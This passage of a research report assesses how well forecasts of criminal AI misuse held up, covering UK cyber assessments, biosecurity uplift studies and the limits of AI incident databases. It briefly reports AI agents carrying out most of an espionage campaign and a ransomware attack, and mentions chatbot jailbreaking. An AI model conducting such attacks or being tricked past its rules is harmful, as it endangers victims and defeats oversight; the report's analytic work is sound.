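A year before the UCL workshop, 26 authors from universities, AI companies and campaign groups published a broader survey, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018). It was based on a workshop in Oxford in February 2017. It covered only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years, so its period ended in early 2023. It presented its scenarios as illustrations, not definitive forecasts.

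The experts' most useful idea was that AI would weaken the trade-off between scale and effectiveness by reducing the work that careful attacks require. Attackers had always had to choose between sending one crude message to a million people and researching one victim carefully. The forecast has turned out to be right for phishing. Bailo and colleagues cite tests in which people clicked on AI-assisted phishing messages at least as often as on human-written ones.

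Brundage and colleagues also named two crimes that the UCL list lacks:

- They expected criminals to automate their customer service, including the dialogue with ransomware victims. In 2025 security researchers found a ransomware gang, Global Group, that offered its partners an AI chatbot for negotiating payments.
- They expected people to copy a company's AI model by sending it questions and studying the answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this to Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Whether that is a crime or only a breach of contract is unsettled.

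Both came to light after the five-year period ended. Brundage and colleagues were therefore right about the kind of crime but expected it too early, although they had warned that some scenarios might not come true within five years.

Brundage and colleagues cite one prediction with a date, from a 2017 poll in which 62% of people at Black Hat, a security conference, believed that attackers would use AI within 12 months. Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented case when they published. The first case with a detailed public account, the voice-clone fraud of March 2019, came after the 12 months had passed. Attackers could have used AI secretly before then, so the prediction may have been right, but nothing on record supports it.

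Miles Brundage told the press that he worried most about automated cyberattacks and drones used for terror, according to BusinessWorld's *Security experts raise the alarm over ‘malicious use’ of AI tech*. Automated cyberattacks have since occurred. Terrorists and criminals use drones, but humans piloted them in the known cases. The scenario that attracted attention, in which an office-cleaning robot carrying a bomb recognises a finance minister, has not happened. None of the scenarios concerned sexual images, although the Reddit videos had appeared shortly before publication.

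### Starting from what offenders were doing

Trend Micro, Europol and UNICRI, a United Nations institute for research on crime and justice, published their joint study in November 2020, three months after the UCL ranking. They held a workshop that March with cybercrime investigators, the International Criminal Court and Europol's outside advisers. They also read criminals' online forums and separated documented misuse from speculation about the future.

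This approach found several things that the UCL workshop did not, including a forum advertisement for bots that imitate human listeners on Spotify to collect royalties. In 2024 US prosecutors charged a musician with using AI-made songs and automated listeners to collect more than $10 million. The approach also found a faked recording, submitted in a British custody dispute, that made the father appear to threaten someone. Bailo and colleagues now treat fabricated evidence, including entire invented chat histories, as a threat to courts.

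They also identified non-consensual pornography as the main use of deepfakes, and devoted a scenario to crimes against children. In it, offenders would give an adult's face the features of a child, invent identities to win children's trust, and make explicit images of a victim to use for blackmail. Less than five years later, Lawal and Jones described blackmail with such images as an existing practice. Pornography already made up 96% of deepfake videos, so identifying it as the main use required little foresight. The scenario about children was a forecast, made before image generators were easily available.

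Two of their other expectations have held up well. They suggested that a cloned voice would make a fake plea from a stranded acquaintance more convincing, as it does in the distress scams the FBI now counts. They also thought that GPT-3, then OpenAI's new language model, would help people with little technical knowledge write malicious code. Most of the hackers Anthropic banned had used Claude for malware or other tools, though not necessarily because they lacked skill.

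Despite their police experience, they made the error about machines. They imagined thieves trapping driverless cars inside a ring of "detour left" signs, and pirates hijacking delivery drones. They thought it safe to assume that criminals would soon have tiny drones that recognise a face and carry a gram of explosive. Six years later, no such case is known. They also imagined offenders using stolen credit cards to fill a city centre with hired cars and delay the police. The Moscow taxi attack of 2022 came close to this, but the hackers didn't need driverless cars because human drivers followed the app's instructions.

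The joint study gave no probabilities either, and it contained dozens of ideas, so some were bound to come true. But it gives forecasters a better place to start. Its correct predictions came mostly from forums, court cases and police files, where offenders had already begun to experiment, while most of the wrong ones came from demonstrations by artists and engineers, who had shown that something was possible without asking whether criminals would find it worth the effort.

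## How have dated forecasts of AI misuse since 2023 turned out?

Since late 2023, British officials have published forecasts of AI misuse that give an end date and a stated likelihood, which the expert studies of 2018 to 2020 lacked. The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, published in October 2023, set out what criminals, hackers and terrorists might do with the technology. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of Britain's signals intelligence agency that defends computer networks, then published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* in January 2024, which covered two years, and *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* in May 2025.

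### What "likely" means in an official forecast

All three documents follow the "probability yardstick" of Britain's intelligence analysts, which gives each phrase a range of percentages.

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% |

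The ranges have gaps, so an analyst who thinks something is 52% likely has to choose between "realistic possibility" and "likely". "Realistic possibility" means close to an even chance, but many people would take it to mean one chance in ten.

The wording of a forecast also changes as other people repeat it. In November 2026 the NCSC called it "highly likely" that attackers would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028 (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). ABC News used "likely to face" in its summary and "will face" in its headline, *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026). A reader who looked up "likely" would find 55–75% instead of the 80–90% for "highly likely", and someone who read only the headline would think the attack certain.

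Many statements in the documents use terms that have no probability range on the scale. The UK government wrote that synthetic media "could" make up a large proportion of online content by 2026, and that criminals would be "less likely" to create novel malware. The NCSC used "almost certain" or "almost certainly" 19 times in its May 2025 assessment and "unlikely" once. Most of the near-certain statements concern trends that had already begun, such as skilled attackers experimenting with automation, so a correct forecast is little evidence of an analyst's good judgement.

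### Ten British statements, marked

| Forecast | Stated likelihood | What happened | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| **UK government, October 2023, to 2025** | | | |
| Criminals' use of AI will speed up scams, voice cloning and the making of child abuse images | Highly likely, 80–90% | American reports of child abuse involving generative AI rose about fourteenfold from 2023 to 2024 | Came |
| AI will fully automate hacking | Unlikely, 25–35% | In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, people still chose the strategy | Did not come |
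| Open-source models will overtake the leading commercial ones | Highly unlikely, 10–20% | The best open models improved but stayed behind | Did not come |
| **NCSC, January 2024, for two years** | | | |
| AI will increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks | Almost certain, 95–100% | Serious British incidents more than doubled, but nobody measured AI's part in this | Cannot be settled |
| AI will contribute to the ransomware threat | Likely, 55–75% | At least one gang offered an AI chatbot for negotiating with victims | Came, on a loose reading |
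| Any help with malware and similar tools will go only to attackers who are already capable | Highly likely, 80–90% | In August 2025 Anthropic described a ransomware seller who seemed to depend on its model Claude | Wrong |
| Attackers will achieve more advanced uses of AI before 2025 | Unlikely, 25–35% | No clear public case dates from 2024 | Did not come |
| **NCSC, May 2025, to 2027** | | | |
| Attackers will develop fully automated, advanced attacks from start to finish | Unlikely, 25–35% | An AI agent did most of the work in the 2025 espionage campaign | Still open |
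| The most significant development will be AI that helps find and exploit software flaws | Highly likely, 80–90% | The number of flaws that companies found and fixed surged in 2026 | Right so far |
| Critical systems will become more vulnerable to advanced attackers if defences lag | Realistic possibility, 40–50% | No agreed measure exists | Cannot be settled |

Six of the ten statements can be scored. Using the middle of each probability range, a well-calibrated forecaster would expect to get 4.6 of those six right, and the officials got five. A stricter scorer would exclude the statements on scams and ransomware, because "speed up" and "contribute" have no threshold, leaving three right out of four against an expected 3.1. Both results fit good calibration, but six statements are far too few to establish it, and the two on automated hacking and advanced uses are almost the same forecast.

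The NCSC was most confident in its prediction of more and worse attacks, but that prediction is also the hardest to check. The centre helped with 430 incidents in the year to August 2024, up from 371 the year before (NCSC, *Risk facing UK widely underestimated, cyber chief to warn*). The following year the total was 429, but the number of "nationally significant" incidents rose from 89 to 204, according to Infosecurity Magazine. A forecaster could therefore report no growth or growth of about 130%, depending on which count they used. The law firm Alston & Bird's summary of the NCSC's review of that year mentions fully automated phishing campaigns aimed at chosen individuals, so attackers were certainly using AI, but it is unknown how many of the 204 incidents would have happened without it.

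The malware forecast in the January 2024 assessment has a different fault, because its text and table disagree. The text confines any help to attackers who are already capable, but the table gives novices "moderate uplift" in making tools and organised criminals only "minimal uplift". The ransomware seller of 2025 fits the table but contradicts the text. Perhaps one refers to advanced malware and the other to simple malware, but the assessment does not explain this. The table also rated moving between computers inside a network as the step AI would help least, which agrees with Anthropic's later records of banned accounts.

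Deadlines need the same care as likelihoods. "By 2025" could mean by the start or the end of that year, and the espionage campaign took place between the two. The ambiguity didn't affect the score for fully automated hacking, because people still directed the campaign. "To 2027" in the newer assessment is just as ambiguous, and its score could depend on which meaning is used.

### A virology test that models passed years early

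Forecasts about AI and biological weapons give probabilities as numbers instead of phrases. For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters" (people with an outstanding record on earlier forecasting questions) to estimate the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%.

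The participants then considered 13 abilities that language models might acquire and estimated how each would change the risk. One was matching the best of five teams of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. The median expert thought this would raise the yearly risk from 0.3% to 1.5%. Participants also estimated when models would acquire each ability, and most did not expect this one until after 2030.

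When the institute and the non-profit SecureBio tested OpenAI's model o3 in April 2025, it matched the top team. This was within months of the survey and at least five years earlier than the experts had forecast. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, found that o3 scored about twice as well as expert virologists on the text-only questions.

By their own reasoning, the experts should then have put the risk near 1.5%. The institute surveyed a second panel later in 2025, after o3's result was public, and the median was again 0.3%. The comparison is rough because the panels had different members and the second panel's question also covered outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage. It still suggests that the test affected people's judgement less once a model had passed it than when passing was hypothetical.

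Events will not show which figure was right, because a year without such an epidemic has a 99.7% chance if the risk is 0.3% and a 98.5% chance if it is 1.5%. Both figures count as a "remote chance" on the British yardstick, so a fivefold increase in the risk would not change the official wording.

Participants also estimated how much safeguards could reduce the risk. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25%. That fell to 0.4% if AI companies also strengthened safeguards against misuse and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their orders and customers. A government that adopts these measures makes the original forecast harder to score because it changes the conditions under which the forecast was made.

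### What 153 novices did in a laboratory

A written test leaves out much of what a weapon-maker would have to do by hand. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested practical skill in a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Each participant had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI models. The other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

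Each person worked alone, with goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The three core tasks were to keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, and produce a type of virus that laboratories use to carry genes. Together, these tasks stand in for the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three tasks, as did five in the internet group (6.6%). So few people succeeded that the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate to a quarter to AI multiplying it by 2.6. The AI group did better at the intermediate steps, leading at 21 of 22, and 69% of its members completed the cell task, compared with 55% of the internet group. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the trial, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times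 as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The effect was small partly because the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, so the AI group ordered its supplies sooner but was no more likely to order the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. Over the weeks, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

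AI made a much larger difference on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy on written and coding tasks in biology from about 5% to over 17%. On a long-form virology test, however, novices with and without access did about equally well. The trial covered only mid-2025 models and people working alone for eight weeks. Newer models are much stronger, and a real offender might take longer or find help.

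### Who predicted the trial best

Before the results of the laboratory trial were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict what share of each group in the trial would complete all three tasks. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the median predictions.

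| | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The superforecasters came closest to the actual success rates, and the virologists did worst. Parry and colleagues suggest that forecasting skill may matter more here than knowledge of the subject, though they warn that the samples are small. But the virologists did better than the superforecasters at predicting how much AI helps, which is the question that matters for misuse. Measured as a ratio, the benefit they predicted was the smallest and the nearest to Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate of 1.4. Their mistake was to expect nearly a third of novices to succeed without AI, perhaps because the tasks had become easy for them.

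After learning the results, the panel lowered its median estimate of the outbreak risk from 0.3% to 0.2%. It predicted that 7% of the AI group would succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Repeating the trial in those years would settle those two predictions. They could easily prove too low if the panel is giving too much weight to one disappointing result from outdated models.

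### Most people expected slower progress

The virology test fits a general pattern in forecasts of AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts about AI, including his own. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

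Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. He also reports that it had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. Todd attributes part of his error to misreading percentages. On a steady trend, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, so low scores can climb very quickly.

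Forecasts have erred in both directions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace described in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress that Lifland and Kokotajlo had helped write. They later revised the figure to 75%. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or national income. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecasts for several benchmarks were close. The clear exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where models beat the median forecast by 20 percentage points.

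Superforecasters were the worst group in Todd's results but the best at forecasting the laboratory trial. This may be because they tend to expect less change than specialists do, which helps when a technology disappoints and hurts when it advances quickly. Their success with the trial is therefore weak evidence that they would forecast AI misuse well in general.

### What models can do, and what criminals do with them

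Forecasts of AI misuse combine an estimate of when models will be able to do something with an estimate of when offenders will use them to do it. Forecasters have tended to predict that abilities would arrive later than they did, as with Cybench and the virology test. Their errors about when offenders will use them are more mixed.

The 2024 elections are the best-known case of expecting AI misuse too early. The UK government had predicted, without giving a likelihood, that political risks from generative AI would become as significant as digital ones such as cybercrime by 2025. The tools were good enough by January 2024, when thousands of New Hampshire voters received a phone call imitating President Joe Biden's voice that discouraged them from voting in the presidential primary two days later. But the expected surge in AI fakes did not come. Meta reported that December that AI content had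 made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during that year's major elections. That figure excludes unnoticed fakes and those on other companies' platforms, so it does not prove that deepfakes had no effect. One plausible reason for the low figure is that making a fake was never the hard part of misleading voters, since an old photograph with a false caption is free and often works.

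Uptake can also be faster than expected, as with the ransomware seller. The NCSC had thought it highly likely that novices would get no help of this kind before 2026.

Hacking may be another case of slow uptake. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform cyberattacks within months. Martin reports that by November, Linux developers had fixed more than a thousand flaws in the operating system's core in one month, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks. However, 73% of those surveyed for Darktrace's *The Threat Landscape* reported a significant impact from AI-powered threats. Darktrace sells protection against such threats, and respondents may not know which attacks involved AI.

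A forecast is easier to update if it separately estimates the chance that models will be able to carry out a fully automated attack and the chance that criminals will then use them for one. Two analysts might both multiply these estimates and get a 30% chance that criminals will carry out such an attack by a certain date.

| | Models able in time | Criminals use them, if able | Forecast | Forecast once models are able |
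|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst A | 90% | 33% | 30% | 33% |
| Analyst B | 33% | 90% | 30% | 90% |

A new model that can run the whole attack should barely change analyst A's estimate but triple analyst B's. A reader who sees only the word "unlikely" can't tell which kind of analyst wrote it. The NCSC did give a reason in May 2025, saying that skilled people would have to "remain in the loop". This is mostly a claim about what models can do, and models have improved rapidly since then, which is a reason to raise the estimate.

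The NCSC's newest forecasts run to 2028. In June 2026, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, the agency judged that attackers would "likely" use AI by then to exploit known flaws in old technology "at scale" across critical infrastructure. Checking that forecast requires deciding how many attacks count as "at scale". A single case would confirm the November ransomware forecast, but "AI-powered malware" could mean malware that queries an AI model while it runs, or any malware that a criminal wrote with AI's help. Under the second meaning, the forecast may already have come true without anyone knowing, because victims rarely learn how an attacker wrote the code.

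## What record of AI crime can forecasts be checked against?

No single record covers AI crime. A forecaster has to choose among news databases, complaints to the police, security companies' reports and AI companies' lists of banned accounts. One entry may stand for a single fraud, a thousand frauds or a news story about a trend, so the choice of record can determine whether a forecast counts as correct.

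### What one entry stands for

Incident databases collect reported harms involving AI, mostly from the press. Volunteers send articles to the AI Incident Database, and editors decide which ones describe an alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a more automated monitor. Software groups articles about the same event, and a language model sorts the groups into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated news. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) gives the sizes of both databases shown in the table below.

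The AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) sorts cases from the AI Incident Database into seven domains of risk and 24 subdomains, and adds no cases of its own. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares this scheme with others. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) gives the tracker's size.

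| Record | What one entry is | Size |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | An alleged harm or near harm involving AI | 1,460 incidents by mid-2026 |
| OECD monitor | A group of news articles about a harm or danger from AI | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards by mid-2026 |
| MIT tracker | A case from the AI Incident Database, sorted by type of risk | 1,366 incidents in March 2026 |
| FBI complaint centre | A complaint that mentions AI | 22,364 complaints in 2025 |
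| Verizon breach report of 2026 | A security incident, with or without AI | More than 31,000 incidents, including over 22,000 confirmed data breaches, in the year to October 2025 |
| Anthropic's study of banned accounts | An account that used the company's AI model for hacking | 832 accounts in the year to March 2026 |

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), the newest edition, labels a complaint "AI Related" if it contains any reference to artificial intelligence. The FBI did not use the label before 2025, so there is no earlier figure to compare. The complaints listed by crime type add up to only 13,496, about 60% of the AI-related total, so a forecast about one type of crime should refer to that type's figure. The AI section gives the losses from distress scams but not the number of complaints. If later editions also omit that number, nobody will be able to use them to check a forecast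 of the average loss per distress scam.

British fraud figures have a similar gap. Members of Cifas, a fraud-prevention non-profit, recorded 217,000 "fraud risk cases" in the first half of 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Fuels Record Number of Fraud Cases*. Cifas named AI as a key driver, but the total covers fraud of every kind.

The telecoms company Verizon collects data on breaches from police forces, insurers and forensic firms around the world, but doesn't sort the breaches by whether the attacker used AI. AI companies can see what an offender typed into their models, which victims can't. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all publish reports on the misuse they find, but each decides which cases to describe.

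### Four rates between a crime and its entry

An AI-enabled fraud enters a record only if the victim notices it, someone reports it, someone recognises that AI was involved, and the people who run the record then include it. Each step lets through only a share of the cases:

recorded cases = true cases × share noticed × share reported × share recognised as AI × share recorded

Mengesha and colleagues describe a longer chain of six filters and also say that the biases at each stage multiply. In the invented example below, the true number of frauds doesn't change.

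| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True AI frauds | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Victims notice | 80%, leaving 800,000 | 80%, leaving 800,000 |
| Somebody reports it | 5%, leaving 40,000 | 6%, leaving 48,000 |
| Somebody recognises the AI | 10%, leaving 4,000 | 20%, leaving 9,600 |
| The record includes it | 50%, leaving 2,000 | 62.5%, leaving 6,000 |

The record triples because 1.2 × 2 × 1.25 = 3. A year of news stories about cloned voices could produce the first two increases, and a new question on a complaint form could produce the third. The record could also stay flat while true fraud doubled, if the share of people who recognised AI fell by half. This could easily happen as fakes improve, or as AI becomes so ordinary that victims stop mentioning it.

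Researchers have roughly estimated some of these rates. Mengesha and colleagues cite an estimate, based on American surveys from 2005 to 2017, that about 4.8% of victims of mass-market consumer fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a non-profit that handles consumer complaints.

Victims may recognise AI even less often in some crimes, such as ransomware, where they see only the locked files. The FBI received 3,611 ransomware complaints in 2025, and only 16 mentioned AI, with no recorded losses. If AI had helped in even half of those attacks, victims would have recognised it less than 1% of the time. That assumption is plausible, because TRM Labs' *The 2026 AI-in-Crime Adoption Index* (2026) finds that most ransomware operations already use AI for phishing and breaking in.

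The formula accounts only for missed cases, but records also include cases in which AI wasn't part of the crime. TRM Labs, which traces cryptocurrency, found that mentions of AI in scam reports had grown about 25-fold since 2022, while reports in which AI was part of the scam had grown about 13-fold. The rest of the growth came from victims who had used a chatbot such as ChatGPT to investigate a scam they had already encountered. The FBI's label requires only a reference to AI, so it probably covers some similar complaints.

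The records can therefore disagree enormously about a single crime. For deepfake investment scams against Americans in 2025, a forecaster could choose any of these figures:

- 21 entries in the AI Incident Database, in a search by Mengesha and colleagues
- 4,356 complaints to the FBI about investment fraud that mentioned AI
- about 62,000 complaints to the FBI about cryptocurrency investment fraud, a crime that Mengesha and colleagues say the FBI links to AI-made media
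- about 1.24 million victims, if only one victim of cryptocurrency investment fraud in 20 complained

The 21 entries are hard to interpret even on their own. Some describe one victim and others a whole criminal operation, so the estimate from Mengesha and colleagues' software ranges from 23 to 970,166 victims.

### What the press reports, and how often

Reporters prefer sudden, dramatic and new harms, and Mengesha and colleagues expect English-speaking victims with money and a public voice to be overrepresented in news coverage. A $25 million theft by fake video call makes the news in many countries, while a $300 theft by cloned voice in a small town probably doesn't. Each case becomes less newsworthy as a crime becomes common. News databases are therefore better for checking forecasts of a crime's first case than forecasts of its growth. Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and data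 from online platforms for harms as widespread as sexual deepfakes.

The AI Incident Database also depends on a small group of people. It had received 5,866 submissions, of which 123 named contributors sent 84%. Most of them submit articles they happen to come across. If a few of the busiest stopped submitting, the number of recorded incidents could fall without any change in crime.

One event often produces several articles. The AI Incident Database groups them by incident, and in March 2026 it held 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents, so counting reports instead of incidents would give a total about four times too high. The OECD monitor groups articles within a moving four-day window, so an article that appears a week after the others may be counted as a new incident.

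Mengesha and colleagues measured the effect in a search on another subject, chatbots and self-harm in the United States. They found eight matching OECD entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Removing duplicates and general stories left one case in 2024 and three in 2025.

General stories are common among the fraud entries too. In July 2026 the monitor listed the OECD's *Global Surge in AI-Driven Fraud and Deepfake Scams* (2026) as an incident, though it combined the FBI's figure of $893 million in losses for 2025 with £1.28 billion in British fraud and reports of gambling fraud in Africa. Three days later it added the OECD's *AI-Driven Fraud and Phishing Attacks Surge Globally* (2026), which was based on a company's report that phishing had risen by 94%, and in August it added the OECD's *AI-Driven Fraud Surges Across Financial and Ecommerce Sectors* (2026). Each counts as one incident, the same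 as a fraud against one family. The first is also dated July 2026 though it includes losses from 2025, so a forecaster counting AI fraud in 2026 would include crimes from the year before.

Late entries cause the reverse problem, because some articles appear months or years after the crime. A count made on 1 January will be too low for the year just ended, and growth will seem to slow in the most recent months. Mengesha and colleagues' software counts a period only after three months have passed.

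Official figures change as well. The FBI warns that a complaint's crime type and loss may change as an investigation proceeds. In its 2025 report, one table shows 349 complaints from people over 60 about threats of violence, and another shows 348. For fake technical support, the first table shows one complaint fewer than the second. In both categories, the losses differ by exactly $149,200. A single complaint, which made up 38% of the losses from threats in the first table, seems to have been moved to technical support fraud in the second.

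Surfshark, which sells online privacy tools, merged the AI Incident Database with a list from the company Resemble.AI and counted 580 deepfake incidents in the first half of 2025, compared with 150 in all of 2024. It concluded that deepfake incidents were rising rapidly. Deepfake crime probably grew, but we can't tell by how much from these counts, because any of the four rates could have changed in either source.

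### Different definitions of an incident

Suppose a bank employee gets a call in a cloned voice, becomes suspicious and refuses to pay. The AI Incident Database could include this as a near harm. The OECD's definition would probably make it a hazard at most, because an incident requires actual harm. The FBI would count it, with a loss of zero, if the employee filed a complaint that mentioned AI. Sidhu and colleagues list two questions as unsolved, when a near miss becomes an incident and whether a repeated failure is one incident or many.

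New laws will add little public data on crime. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report "serious incidents", such as a death or serious harm to property, but doesn't oblige the authorities to publish the reports. California's law covers only a handful of leading AI developers and very severe events, and it doesn't require the reports to be published either. An ordinary voice-clone fraud would probably fall outside both laws.

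### Two studies of recorded cases

Some researchers collect cases and code them by hand, which can reveal patterns that a total hides. *AI-driven fraud as an emerging cyber risk* (2026) covers 167 documented AI and deepfake frauds around the world between 2019 and 2025. It starts from the theory that crime happens when a motivated offender meets a suitable target without effective protection, and uses the cases to examine how AI changes those conditions. It has four main findings:

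- Frauds rose sharply after 2022, when generative AI tools became available to the public.
- The victims shifted from companies towards individuals.
- Companies suffered most of the losses at first, but individuals later bore a growing part.
- Targeted regulation in China seems to have reduced people's exposure.

The 167 cases from seven years equal less than 1% of the AI complaints that the FBI received in 2025 alone, so the sample could easily be unrepresentative. The four rates are most likely to distort the finding of a rise after 2022, because the public learned about generative AI just as criminals got access to it, and more people could recognise and report such fraud.

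The shift towards individuals has some support from elsewhere. In the FBI's figures for 2025, victims lost about 21 times as much to AI-related investment fraud, which mainly hits individuals, as to AI-related business email compromise. The Chinese result could reflect effective regulation, or fewer cases becoming public. A survey of Chinese victims before and after the rules took effect would help to distinguish these explanations.

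In *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, Huwyler (2025) classified 133 incidents from the AI Incident Database that were reported between 30 May and 17 November 2025. He put 81 of them (61%) under misuse and 36 (27%) under unreliable outputs, such as invented facts. This is good evidence that misuse was the main subject of the cases entering the database in those months, but it doesn't mean that 61% of harm from AI is crime.

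First, Huwyler's misuse category is wider than crime. It includes deepfakes and disinformation, as well as tricking a chatbot into breaking its rules and employees' use of AI tools that their company hasn't approved. Second, some kinds of harm are more likely than others to be recorded in the database. If misuse caused 20% of all harms but those harms were six times as likely as others to be recorded, misuse would make up 60% of the entries. Huwyler suspects that companies keep quiet about biased or deteriorating systems.

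The classification is also uncertain. Elsewhere in the paper, Huwyler says the 133 incidents came from 2019 to 2025 and that unreliable outputs and bias were the most common problems. This description and the one behind the 61% figure cannot both be right, so the incidents need to be recounted before anyone uses 61% as a base rate.

### One question, three records

One forecasting question is "In the year to 31 October 2025, will AI-enabled attacks cause data breaches at three or more financial firms with at least 1,000 employees?" Mengesha and colleagues searched both news databases for such breaches and compared the results with Verizon's figures.

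| Record | Year to October 2024 | Year to October 2025 | Three or more in the second year? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | 1 entry | 2 entries | No |
| OECD monitor | 3 entries | 4 entries | Yes |
| Verizon, breaches at large financial firms | 117 | 50 | Yes, if most attackers used AI |

Both answers from the news databases could change on closer reading. The two entries in the AI Incident Database describe between 11 and 42 breaches, so counting firms instead of entries would probably change its "no" to a "yes". The OECD's four entries may include duplicates, which could change its "yes" to a "no". Verizon's totals can be used to answer the question only by assuming, as Mengesha and colleagues do, that practically all sophisticated attacks on the sector now use AI in some way. A forecaster who required proof of AI use in each case would find none in those totals.

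A forecast of growth is even harder to check. The number of breaches doubled in the first record, rose by a third in the second and fell by 57% in the third. Mengesha and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to chance and to changes in which organisations send Verizon their data. Verizon's count for financial firms of all sizes, though, rose from 927 to 1,300.

Forecasting the first case of a crime avoids these counting problems, but the result depends more on how the question is worded. In July 2026 the security company Sysdig disclosed JadePuffer, which it called the first documented ransomware attack run by an AI agent. According to TRM Labs, the agent searched the network, stole passwords, moved between computers and encrypted files without a person directing the technical work. But it left the victim no reliable way to pay. The answer to whether an AI agent would carry out a ransomware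 attack "from start to finish" by the end of 2026 could therefore be "yes" based on Sysdig's account, or "no" if "finish" means collecting a ransom. The FBI's figures couldn't settle the question because they have no category for attacks run by an agent.

In May 2025, the NCSC forecast that fully automated, advanced attacks were unlikely to be developed by 2027. That forecast has already failed if JadePuffer counts as "advanced", but the NCSC didn't define the term precisely enough to tell.

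### A better wording

Mengesha and colleagues recommend that every question name who is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event to count and over what period. The forecaster should also fix when to consult the record and who will judge the evidence. With that done, the question about financial firms could read:

"Between 1 January and 31 December 2027, will attackers who used AI steal data from at least three financial firms that each have 1,000 or more employees?"

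The resolution criteria would then say:

- An attack counts as AI-enabled only if the firm, a court, a government agency or the security company that investigated it publicly describes something an AI system did in the attack.
- Each firm counts once, however many articles or database entries mention it.
- The date of the theft decides whether it falls in 2027. If nobody knows that date, the date of the first public report applies.
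- The judges search the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor on 30 June 2028, and a case in either is enough.
- Two people who haven't seen the forecasts read the original articles and decide separately. A third settles any disagreement.
- If one database closes, the other is enough. If both close, the question is void.

The rule about judges matters because careful people disagree. Mengesha and colleagues had human raters decide whether incidents matched a precisely worded question. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, pairs of raters averaged 0.56 on injuries involving self-driving cars and 0.68 on chatbots. A language model's ratings matched the humans' about as well as the humans' matched each other, though the test had only three or four raters per question. Software could do the first search, but people should check the cases that decide the outcome.

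Waiting six months will catch many late articles, but not all. A longer wait would give a more complete answer, but forecasters would learn from it later.

A repeated survey is often better than a database for measuring how fast a crime is growing. Gallup, for example, asks a sample of the population whether they have been scammed, so its figures don't depend on victims complaining to the authorities. They still depend on victims noticing the fraud and recognising the AI. Forecasters could use the survey for the total number of scams and treat the share involving AI as a separate, less certain question.

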